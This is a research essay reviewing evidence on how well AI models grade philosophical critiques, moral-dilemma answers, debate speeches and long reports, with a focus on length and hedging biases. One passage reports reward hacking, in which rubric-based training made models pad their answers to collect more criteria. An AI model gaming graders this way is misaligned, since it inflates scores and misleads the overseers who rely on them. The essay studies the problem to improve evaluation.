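Other rules in the rubric settle choices that might otherwise divide raters. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but usually not its strength. Saying that most philosophers reject a view adds no strength. If a position is ambiguous, raters should give most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of instruction for answers that could reasonably receive more than one grade.

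### Scoring the judges

The paper's main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the judge orders a pair as the expert does, the error is 0. If the judge reverses the order, the error is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if it rates the two critiques equally, the error is half that gap. The researchers average the errors over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

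Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a judge rates them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The judge correctly puts the best critique first but reverses the other two, which the expert rated 0.4 apart. Averaged over the three pairs, its error is (0 + 0 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.13. A judge that guessed would reverse each pair half the time, for an expected error of (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.27.

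A simpler measure, such as the average squared difference from the expert's rating, would reward a judge for rating every critique near the average. The average overall rating in the dataset is a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a judge that gave every critique that number. Ranking avoids this problem, but it can't use positions with only one critique.

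On 856 pairs of critiques, GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 and get about half of the total gap wrong, which means GPT-5 got roughly 23% of it wrong. Newer and larger models generally did better, and the weakest did no better than chance.

Turning on extended reasoning made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

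However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the experiment compared some written reasoning with more written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a later test of reasoning against none. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it had to give a rating immediately and 0.050 when it could reason first. The test was small, but it suggests some reasoning helps a strong judge.

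### Scores in August 2026

The main LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. It can't be compared directly with the ranking errors in the 2025 paper.

The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' ratings, because those ratings are noisy. An ideal judge's correlation with one expert is the square root of the correlation between two experts, so if each critique had one rating, two experts would correlate at about 0.72. Some critiques have several ratings, so the correlation between experts is probably lower. In the IdeaScientist and InsightPro studies, experts scoring research ideas correlated at 0.56 and 0.57. The difference fits the theory that arguments are easier to grade, but the LMCA raters also had a more detailed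 rubric and more practice.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and DTBench and ACCoRD, the two tests scored by rule, make up 20% each. The index's ceiling is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

The index is an imperfect guide to how well a model judges arguments. A leading model can get nearly 20 points from DTBench alone. Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, so it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on both rule-based tests. Cooper and colleagues report that index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling in about August 2027.

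### Where the raters disagreed

To test the ratings, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. By the end, most of the large disagreements had shrunk to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one case, they largely agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views on its conclusion. That agreement is the most direct support for grading arguments, though it is a single case.

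Cooper and colleagues also compared GPT-5's ratings of the 52 critiques with the researchers' ratings. They averaged the errors across the dimensions, giving half the weight to the overall rating. The researchers' initial ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison favours the researchers because their own final ratings are part of the average.

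A fairer comparison measures how far another researcher's and GPT-5's ratings each were from Emery Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

| Other researcher | Critiques | Researcher's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 did worse than all three, though part of its larger error may come from using the scale differently rather than from ranking the critiques badly. On PRBench, by contrast, the best model judges matched a second expert in law and finance, but experts had already written down what to look for in each answer.

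The raters' large initial disagreements often arose because they read a position or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Vague critiques were a particular problem. Models sometimes made a good point, apparently by accident, and then misinterpreted it, and the raters disagreed about how much credit to give.

They also disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume. One position compares using IVF to select a deaf child with deafening a newborn. The critique of this comparison relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view intuitive, but it has well-known philosophical problems. The critique looks fairly strong to a rater who sets those problems aside, but weaker once they are considered.

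Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about interpretation. Another was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the intuition.

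The last disagreement was over a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by force if necessary, to spread resources more equally. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered that objection.

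The same thing could easily happen with PSA screening. Suppose the position is that a 55-year-old man should have the test because it prevents deaths, and the critique is that it also finds harmless cancers. Physicians on both sides would probably call the critique correct and relevant. But to rate its strength, they have to decide how much it should lower someone's confidence in screening, which depends on how they weigh the deaths prevented against the side effects. Physicians who disagree about screening would then disagree about the critique's strength too. Grading arguments probably helps most when a critique exposes a logical error or a false claim, and least when it sets one value against another.

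### One main rater and signs of authorship

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version, so a high LMCA score largely means agreement with one researcher. The second ratings show that her judgements aren't eccentric, but most of them came from people who worked on the same project. The paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results.

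Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest model judges. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it misses mistakes she and the models shared, so it may make the models look slightly better than they are.

The researchers hid each critique's source from the raters, but the style often revealed it. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could get a good score by recognising these patterns without following the arguments.

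Some evidence suggests that at least one judge makes the opposite mistake and overrates model-written text. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen3.6-27B gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written ones and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Selection may explain some of the difference, because the researchers deliberately included some bad model-written critiques that other judges had rated highly.

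Paraphrasing the critiques barely changed Qwen's ratings, and a version fine-tuned on LMCA kept most of its advantage on the paraphrases. The judge therefore wasn't relying on exact wording. It could still have been responding to a confident tone or a familiar line of argument, since a paraphrase can preserve both.

### Longer answers to moral dilemmas

Rating one objection to one stated position is only part of grading an essay. A long answer may contain a dozen arguments, and a grader has to check whether the author has weighed them sensibly and whether any important ones are missing. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses rubrics for this, covering 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Fifty-three moral philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

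Most of the criteria cover how a model reasons, such as whether it identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they relate to one another and suggests a workable course of action. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. Models can in principle earn full marks for either choice, though some criteria penalise harmful or illegal advice.

Two experts checked whether responses met the criteria and agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. GPT-5, the best model judge, had a macro F1 of 0.775. The researchers instead chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model that scored 0.763 at about an eightieth of the cost.

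The judges probably do worse than a second expert here. When two graders mark "met" equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.875. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because *MOREBENCH* reports each judge's lowest macro F1 across five groups of responses.

The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned choice, and another group did the same for the alternative. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly.

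The random assignment makes this weak evidence of neutrality. If every rubric strongly favoured one of the two choices, each group would still have argued for the favoured choice in about half the dilemmas, so their averages would be similar. Detecting the bias would require comparing the two scores within each dilemma and checking whether the gaps were larger than differences in writing quality could explain.

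Whoever writes the benchmark's criteria also has to decide how much caution is useful. In its reasoning before the final answer, Claude Opus 4.1 met 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 71% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers found that Claude often analysed the considerations from a distance and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Someone who has to make a decision might well agree that this is unhelpful. But if two choices are evenly balanced, a criterion that requires a firm recommendation would penalise an honest answer.

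Long responses have more chances to meet criteria, so *MOREBENCH* also reports a corrected score, which multiplies the original by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. A model that scores 0.6 with responses averaging 2,000 characters gets a corrected score of 0.3. The correction changed the top-ranked model in the GPT-5 family from the middle-sized one to the largest. It is crude, because it penalises an extra paragraph equally whether the paragraph repeats a point or explains a difficult trade-off.

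### Debate speeches

Debate judges are supposed to mark how well a speaker argues, whatever they think of the motion. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) tested whether models can do the same, using 631 opening speeches that averaged 614 words. Human debaters had given 152 of them, and older computer systems had produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

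The researchers replaced one person in each pair of human raters with a model and measured agreement again. Some of the 23 models agreed with the remaining person at least as well as the replaced person had. This comparison is fair for the same reason PRBench's is.

However, the strongest judges used the scale differently from people. Qwen2.5-72B and people both gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Such a judge can rank speeches well and still be unsuitable for deciding which ones pass a fixed mark.

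The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The five best judges all rated these above the human experts' speeches, but no people rated them, so the study can't show whether the arguments were actually better. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards style may explain some of the difference, since GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, while the human ones were transcripts of recordings. The single rating also combines argument, relevance, factual accuracy and style, which makes it hard to tell what a judge is rewarding. A debate speech only has to make the best case for one side, whereas a good answer about PSA screening has to treat both sides fairly.

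## Do length and hedging mislead model judges?

A fair answer about PSA screening will usually be longer and more qualified than a one-sided answer. If model judges reward length or penalize doubt, a padded answer can score higher than a good one, or an overconfident answer higher than an honest one.

Length can distort grades through the judge or through the rubric. A judge may miss errors in a long text, or treat the number of topics it covers as a sign that it answers the question. A rubric that lists things to include gives a longer answer more chances to earn points, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. A better judge would miss fewer errors but would still award the extra points.

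### Judging very long texts

Most tests of model judges use short texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven tests whose outputs average between 94 and 446 tokens (words or word fragments). The paper's own test, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 judging tasks with outputs that average 9,250 tokens.

The tasks cover five scenarios: AI-written research reports, surveys of computer science research, creative writing, long chains of reasoning that end in an answer, and systematic reviews of medical evidence. For the chains of reasoning, accuracy is the share of final answers that the judge correctly marks as right or wrong. For the rest, it is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the human graders did.

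The table shows the average accuracy of five recent judges. It leaves out creative writing, which has no suitable reference answers.

| Judge | No guidance | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

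Chen and colleagues compare these scores with the 50% that guessing would earn. This makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because ties count as errors. A judge that gave every report 8 out of 10 would score zero without ever preferring a worse report. Refusals to grade and texts too long for the judge to process also count as errors. Still, some judges did rank the texts badly. Without guidance, GPT-5.2's ranking of the surveys by content had almost no correlation with the experts' ranking (−0.07), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's had a correlation of 0.83.

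Rubrics and references helped on some tasks but not others. Across all eight judge set-ups in the study, a rubric raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 0.55 to 0.71. Experts agreed with one another about 68% of the time on those reports, so the judges may have come close to expert level, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. A reference answer raised accuracy on the reasoning tasks from 0.55 to 0.82. But rubrics lowered accuracy on the content of the surveys and on the medical reviews, though the medical scores are imprecise because they come from only 90 pairs of reviews.

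To check whether length itself was the problem, Chen and colleagues split each of the six datasets into quarters by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges across them. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer in the surveys, the reasoning tasks and a second set of research reports. In the first set of reports, it peaked in the second-shortest quarter. It didn't fall for creative writing, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern. The declines don't prove that length caused the errors, because harder problems tend to produce longer chains of reasoning.

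Judges can also do poorly when length bias isn't the main cause. On creative writing, they agreed with people only 58% of the time, even though the two texts in each pair had similar lengths.

Two cases show more directly how a long report can get a high score from a model judge. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly general software instructions, with a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a new communication method from Anthropic, and received a report of about 14,000 tokens, mainly about a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max scored it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

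Both reports are long and miss the question, so the cases fit the idea that judges mistake coverage for substance. However, Qwen3-Max scored them 3.4 and 3.5 points higher than humans did, and such similar gaps could partly reflect generous marking in general. A cleaner test would compare its scores for the same report with and without the irrelevant material.

### How padding raises a rubric score

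Suppose a rubric for the PSA question offers 20 points and has one penalty. A short answer covers the benefit, the harmless cancers and the man's own priorities. A padded version adds paragraphs on other causes of a raised PSA, how the blood test works and the value of talking to a doctor.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the size of the benefit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
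| Explains the harmless cancers that screening finds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ties the choice to his priorities | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names another cause of a raised PSA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Describes how the test works | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells him to talk to a clinician | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Includes material that doesn't help him decide | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Score | | 14/20 = 0.70 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

The judge graded correctly here. The padding met three more criteria and triggered one penalty, so the score went up. If an extra paragraph has probability *p* of meeting a 2-point criterion and probability *q* of triggering the 3-point penalty, adding it raises the score on average whenever 2*p* is greater than 3*q*. Once an answer has triggered the penalty, further irrelevant paragraphs don't lower the score.

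Some of the added material may be useful, which is presumably why the rubric's author included those criteria, so a higher score for a longer answer is not always a mistake. It becomes one when the extra points outweigh the difficulty a reader has in finding the advice.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* tested how answer length affects scores. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,520. Both models' rubric scores rose with length.

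Poor grading probably doesn't explain the increase. In the study's check against physicians' verdicts on DeepSeek's answers, the automated grader had a macro F1 of 0.930. But the check covered only the 122 questions, out of 406, that were based on laboratory records. The experiment also can't show how much of the extra text would have helped a patient.

Training can strengthen the effect if developers reward a model for its rubric scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 during one training run. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to whether answers met criteria that require something to be absent. In another run, on HealthBench, answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. These correlations don't prove that the rubrics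 caused the growth.

Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) used rubric-based rewards to train a medical model, and its average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364. A version trained on human-written rubrics averaged 425. The researchers warn that a model can find other shortcuts while keeping its answers short.

An answer that covers more of the question can be both longer and better, so a correlation between length and score isn't enough to show bias. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams and then grade all the answers against rubrics. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7. But the configurations that wrote longer answers overall didn't earn higher scores, and Lin concludes that the judges weren't rewarding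 length.

That conclusion rests on six writers from two model families, and no people graded the answers. Exam questions also call for a limited number of points, whereas medical advice can go on almost indefinitely. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) likewise found little or no correlation between length and score for image descriptions (−0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi-K2.6). How much judges reward length therefore seems to depend on the rubric and the task.

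### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI now treats length as a problem for HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, warns that longer answers can raise scores without being more useful. The company ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity, estimated how scores rose with length, and subtracts that estimate:

adjusted score = original score − *r* × (length − 2,000) / 500

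Length is measured in characters, and *r* is the penalty for each additional 500 characters. On the main benchmark, *r* is 2.99 points out of 100. Answers that average fewer than 2,000 characters receive a bonus at the same rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same formula for newer models.

| Model | Average length | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
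| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The adjustment turns GPT-5.1 Instant's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.3 Instant into a tie. GPT-5.5 has the highest original score in the table but falls behind GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra after the adjustment. Anyone comparing the original scores would have concluded that OpenAI's newer models had got worse at health questions.

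Better answers can still be shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 with answers averaging 1,514 characters, while GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9 with answers averaging 1,922. The newer model was ahead even before it received a bonus for shorter answers.

The penalty is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses just the 34 shared criteria. This difference suggests that most of the reward for length comes from criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. But models already score about 95 on the shared criteria, so longer answers can't raise that score much.

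The adjustment is a rough correction. Asking a model for more detail can add useful information, padding and conditions at once, and a single slope can't separate their effects. OpenAI also estimated the slope from its own models, and another company's models might use extra words better or worse. Without a lower limit, the formula would give an empty answer a bonus of almost 12 points.

### Adding doubt to a correct answer

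*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) isolated the effect of hedging by changing an answer's wording while keeping its content the same. Its test, EMBER, used 2,000 answers to short factual questions, which people had already marked correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added a phrase to each answer that was either confident, such as "very confidently", or doubtful, such as "I'm not sure". People then checked that the new wording sounded natural.

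Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the response, and decided whether the response was correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Doubtful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
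| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

A few words of doubt made GPT-4o reject about a fifth of the correct answers, even though it had been given the right answer. The same words hardly affected Llama 3 70B and slightly improved GPT-4 Turbo's grading. The researchers say larger models were generally more robust, but GPT-4o's result shows that a strong model can still be vulnerable.

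Doubtful phrases also made GPT-4o reject more of GPT-4's incorrect answers, raising its accuracy on them from 82.1% to 88.6%. But its accuracy on all 2,000 answers fell by about 10 percentage points, so it seems to have become stricter in general rather than better at spotting errors.

Confident or doubtful phrases barely changed human graders' accuracy. Nine people marked 100 answers each, with three people assigned to each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% with no added phrase, 87.3% with confident phrases and 87.0% with doubtful ones. A sample this small could miss a change of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's. The graders agreed with each other a little less on the doubtful answers (kappa 0.68) than on the unmodified ones (kappa 0.79).

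These graders also had the reference answer, which made it easy to ignore the tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studied people deciding whether to rely on an answer and found that they trust overconfident models too much. A specialist grading a contested question has no reference answer that settles it, so EMBER doesn't show that specialists would ignore confident wording.

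EMBER also tested pairs in which one answer was correct and the other incorrect. Adding phrases expressing doubt to only the correct answer reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%, a much smaller effect than when it graded answers one at a time. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B chose answers from the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time. Adding phrases expressing doubt to those answers reduced that to 22.8%.

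The drop to 22.8% is large but hard to interpret. Both answers in that comparison could be correct, and a reader might reasonably prefer "5,000 milliseconds" to "I'm not sure, but 5,000 milliseconds", since there is no good reason to doubt a simple conversion. But an accurate answer about whether MRI scans make PSA screening safer would include doubt. EMBER shows that judges react to doubtful wording, but it doesn't test whether they can distinguish justified from needless doubt.

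### How to mark "likely, unless"

Long answers often contain hedges that carry information. Suppose a criterion reads "States that he should have an MRI scan before any biopsy", and an answer includes "He should probably have an MRI first, unless the wait would be long." One judge might fail it because the recommendation isn't firm. Another might pass it because it recommends the scan in ordinary circumstances. A third might base its grade on whether a long wait is a good reason to skip the scan, which the criterion doesn't mention.

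A score can depend heavily on whether the judge counts a qualified statement as meeting a criterion. If an answer meets four of ten equal criteria outright and qualifies the other six, a strict judge will score it 40% and a lenient judge 100%. Each judge could be consistent, so repeating the grading wouldn't reveal the problem. Rules that score only right, wrong or "I don't know" also don't specify how to score a qualified answer.

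The rubric's author could split the criterion in two, with one mark for recommending the scan and another for naming a valid exception. But this would encourage models to add exceptions. An answer that lists every conceivable exception might then score higher than one that names the exception most likely to matter.

Experts also find this kind of criterion hard. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied a piece of evidence correctly to a particular patient. Their kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on that stage and from 0.64 to 0.81 on whether the answer had cited the right evidence. The automated grader was also weakest at applying evidence, with a kappa of 0.70. Applying evidence often means adding conditions, though the researchers didn't compare hedged answers with unhedged ones.

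### When a test rewards caveats

Some tests treat caveats as a strength. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on political topics. The prompts in each pair take opposing sides. For example, one asks for an argument for a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

The main measure is even-handedness, meaning whether both responses have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Length matters here because a large difference can indicate unfairness.

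A second measure covers opposing perspectives, including "however" and "although" statements, caveats and uncertainty. Anthropic tells the grader to score each response from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for one so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Grok 4 in 34%. Anthropic presents a higher percentage as more frequent consideration of counterarguments, even though many readers would find an answer at the top of the scale useless.

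The same caveat can therefore raise or lower an answer's score, depending on the evaluation. The invented PSA answer's reasons for declining the test would earn credit here but might lose points under a rubric that rewards a firm recommendation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra report lists fewer excessive caveats on harmless requests among the model's improvements.

Anthropic also checked whether other graders gave the same results. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation.

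The six models' average even-handedness score was about 90%, so two graders would often agree by chance. If each grader passed 90% of pairs, 92% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56, which is only moderate.

Graders agreed less on caveats, scored as "opposing perspectives", than on even-handedness. Anthropic correlated the scores that different graders gave the tested models. Between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, it was above 0.99 for even-handedness and 0.89 for opposing perspectives. With only six models, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with anything from no relation to an almost perfect one.

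Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs because the response hadn't done what the user asked. GPT-5 accepted empty hedging as balance, whereas the older judges in EMBER showed the opposite bias and rejected correct answers for sounding unsure. Anthropic doesn't say how often GPT-5 passed such pairs, so the finding is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate GPT-5's error rate.

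### Length and hedging together

The best-supported of these effects is that longer answers can earn higher rubric scores. Recent models scored higher on two sets of medical rubrics when researchers asked them to write more. Evidence that judges become less accurate on longer texts is mixed, since four recent judges showed a general decline in only three of LongJudgeBench's six datasets. The strongest evidence that judges penalise answers that express doubt comes from models available in 2024, and those models differed widely. GPT-5 graded vague political answers leniently, which suggests that the penalty may not carry over to newer judges or other tasks.

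None of these experiments varied length and hedging independently. EMBER added only a few words to short answers. LongJudgeBench used long texts but didn't change how certain they sounded. OpenAI's verbosity settings probably changed both, because longer answers have more room for qualifications.

Correcting for length can discourage hedging. The sentence in the invented PSA answer about the uncertain benefit of MRI scans is about 125 characters long, so OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench would lower the score by roughly 0.75 points. If a criterion rewards the sentence, the gain easily exceeds this penalty, but if none does, the model would score higher by leaving out the uncertainty.

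A direct test would use four versions of the same answer: short and plain, short and hedged, long and plain, and long and hedged. Experts would first have to confirm that the extra text added nothing useful and that the hedges were justified, though in a contested domain they may disagree about the hedges.

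## Do rubrics, reference answers and training make judges reliable?

Suppose a model judge gives the hedged PSA answer 2 out of 5 and a physician gives it 5. The judge may lack the correct figure of one death prevented for every 456 men. It may have the figure but interpret a criterion such as "takes a clear position" as ruling out conditional advice. Or it may have the facts and interpret the criteria correctly but be biased toward confident prose.

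These failures of knowledge, criteria and taste need different remedies. A reference answer supplies missing knowledge, and this worked well in the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues. A better rubric can clarify the criteria, and can also supply knowledge if it includes the relevant facts. Taste is harder to correct with instructions, so researchers have also tried training judges on experts' ratings, showing them rated examples, and pooling several judges in the hope that their biases cancel out.

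### Five ways to instruct a judge

At RAND, a US research organisation, Dev and colleagues compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge receives the experts' rubric and the answer in one prompt and returns a score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the grader, more detailed rules and examples of awkward cases.
- List of items: the judge checks one rubric item at a time and gives it 0 or 1, and a program adds up the points.
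- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy tries many versions of the prompt and keeps those that produce the smallest grading errors on a practice set.

The methods were tested on four expert-graded sets: 235 school essays, 48 long answers about biology techniques (BioTAQ), 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA), and 596 responses to harmful requests (HarmBench).

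The table gives the errors on BioTAQ, whose rubrics have 1 to 22 items. An error of 0.120 means the judge's mark was, on average, 12% of the scale away from the average of three biologists' marks. BioTAQ's rubrics are already split into separate items, so the researchers didn't use criteria decomposition there.

| Grader | Single rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
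| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Non-experts | 0.187 | – | – | – |

The simplest method, a single rubric, gave the lowest error, but the margin is unreliable with only 48 answers. For GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval for the error is 0.086 to 0.163 with a single rubric and 0.096 to 0.201 with a list of items. The three smaller models all did better when they graded one item at a time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell by two-fifths. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

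### Why elaborate prompts often did worse

On HarmBench, methods more elaborate than a single rubric raised GPT-4.1's error. It was 0.098 with a single rubric, 0.235 with criteria decomposition, 0.436 with metaprompting and 0.469 with DSPy.

The practice data probably caused part of the trouble with DSPy and criteria decomposition. Both methods need graded answers to tune on, and expert-graded answers are scarce, so the researchers generated artificial ones. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, o4-mini graded it, and the researchers kept it only if the two scores matched. This filter removes mislabelled answers, but it probably also removes some of the borderline cases a judge most needs to practise on, because the two models may disagree about them. Dev and colleagues think the tuned prompts overfitted to the artificial answers and so didn't suit the real ones.

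On TwistDNA, four of the five judges did much worse with DSPy than with a single rubric. Their errors ranged from 0.038 to 0.060 with the rubric, but all four had an error of exactly 0.188 with DSPy. Identical errors suggest that the four judges gave identical marks, and perhaps gave almost every attempt the same mark.

Metaprompting doesn't tune on practice answers, so it must have failed on HarmBench for another reason. Dev and colleagues suggest that the extra detail can add noise. A rewritten rubric can also drift from the original, which the experts had used on the two biology sets. But metaprompting did no harm on the school essays, where GPT-4.1's error was 0.131 with it and 0.134 without. A developer can't know in advance whether an elaborate prompt will do harm, so each one needs to be checked against expert grades.

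### The comparison with non-experts

The non-experts on BioTAQ were three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. GPT-4.1's average error over three runs was 0.053 lower than theirs, a statistically significant difference. Controlling for grader identity shrank the gap to 0.015, which was no longer significant. It also lowered the non-expert baseline from 0.187 to 0.137, which suggests that one of the three assistants graded nearly as well as the model.

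The null result is also weak evidence, because the researchers calculated that the test could reliably detect only a gap of 0.080 or more. On the school essays, GPT-4.1 did beat three administrative assistants by a small but significant 0.030. Neither comparison shows that the judge could replace an expert.

The difference in cost is much clearer. GPT-4.1 graded the 48 biology answers for about $0.16 in 16 seconds, while each non-expert took four hours and cost $240. That makes the judge 1,500 times cheaper and 900 times faster. The non-experts earned more than most online workers, but the judge would still be 400 times cheaper at the rates of a common crowd-work platform. These figures exclude the cost of the expert grades that the researchers needed to check how well the judge graded.

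Dev and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because they were slower and more expensive and their results were harder to reproduce. Current judges are also much stronger than GPT-4.1, so the ranking of the five methods may have changed. The advice to start with the experts' own rubric is still sensible, since it takes almost no effort to try.

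### Whose reading of the rubric?

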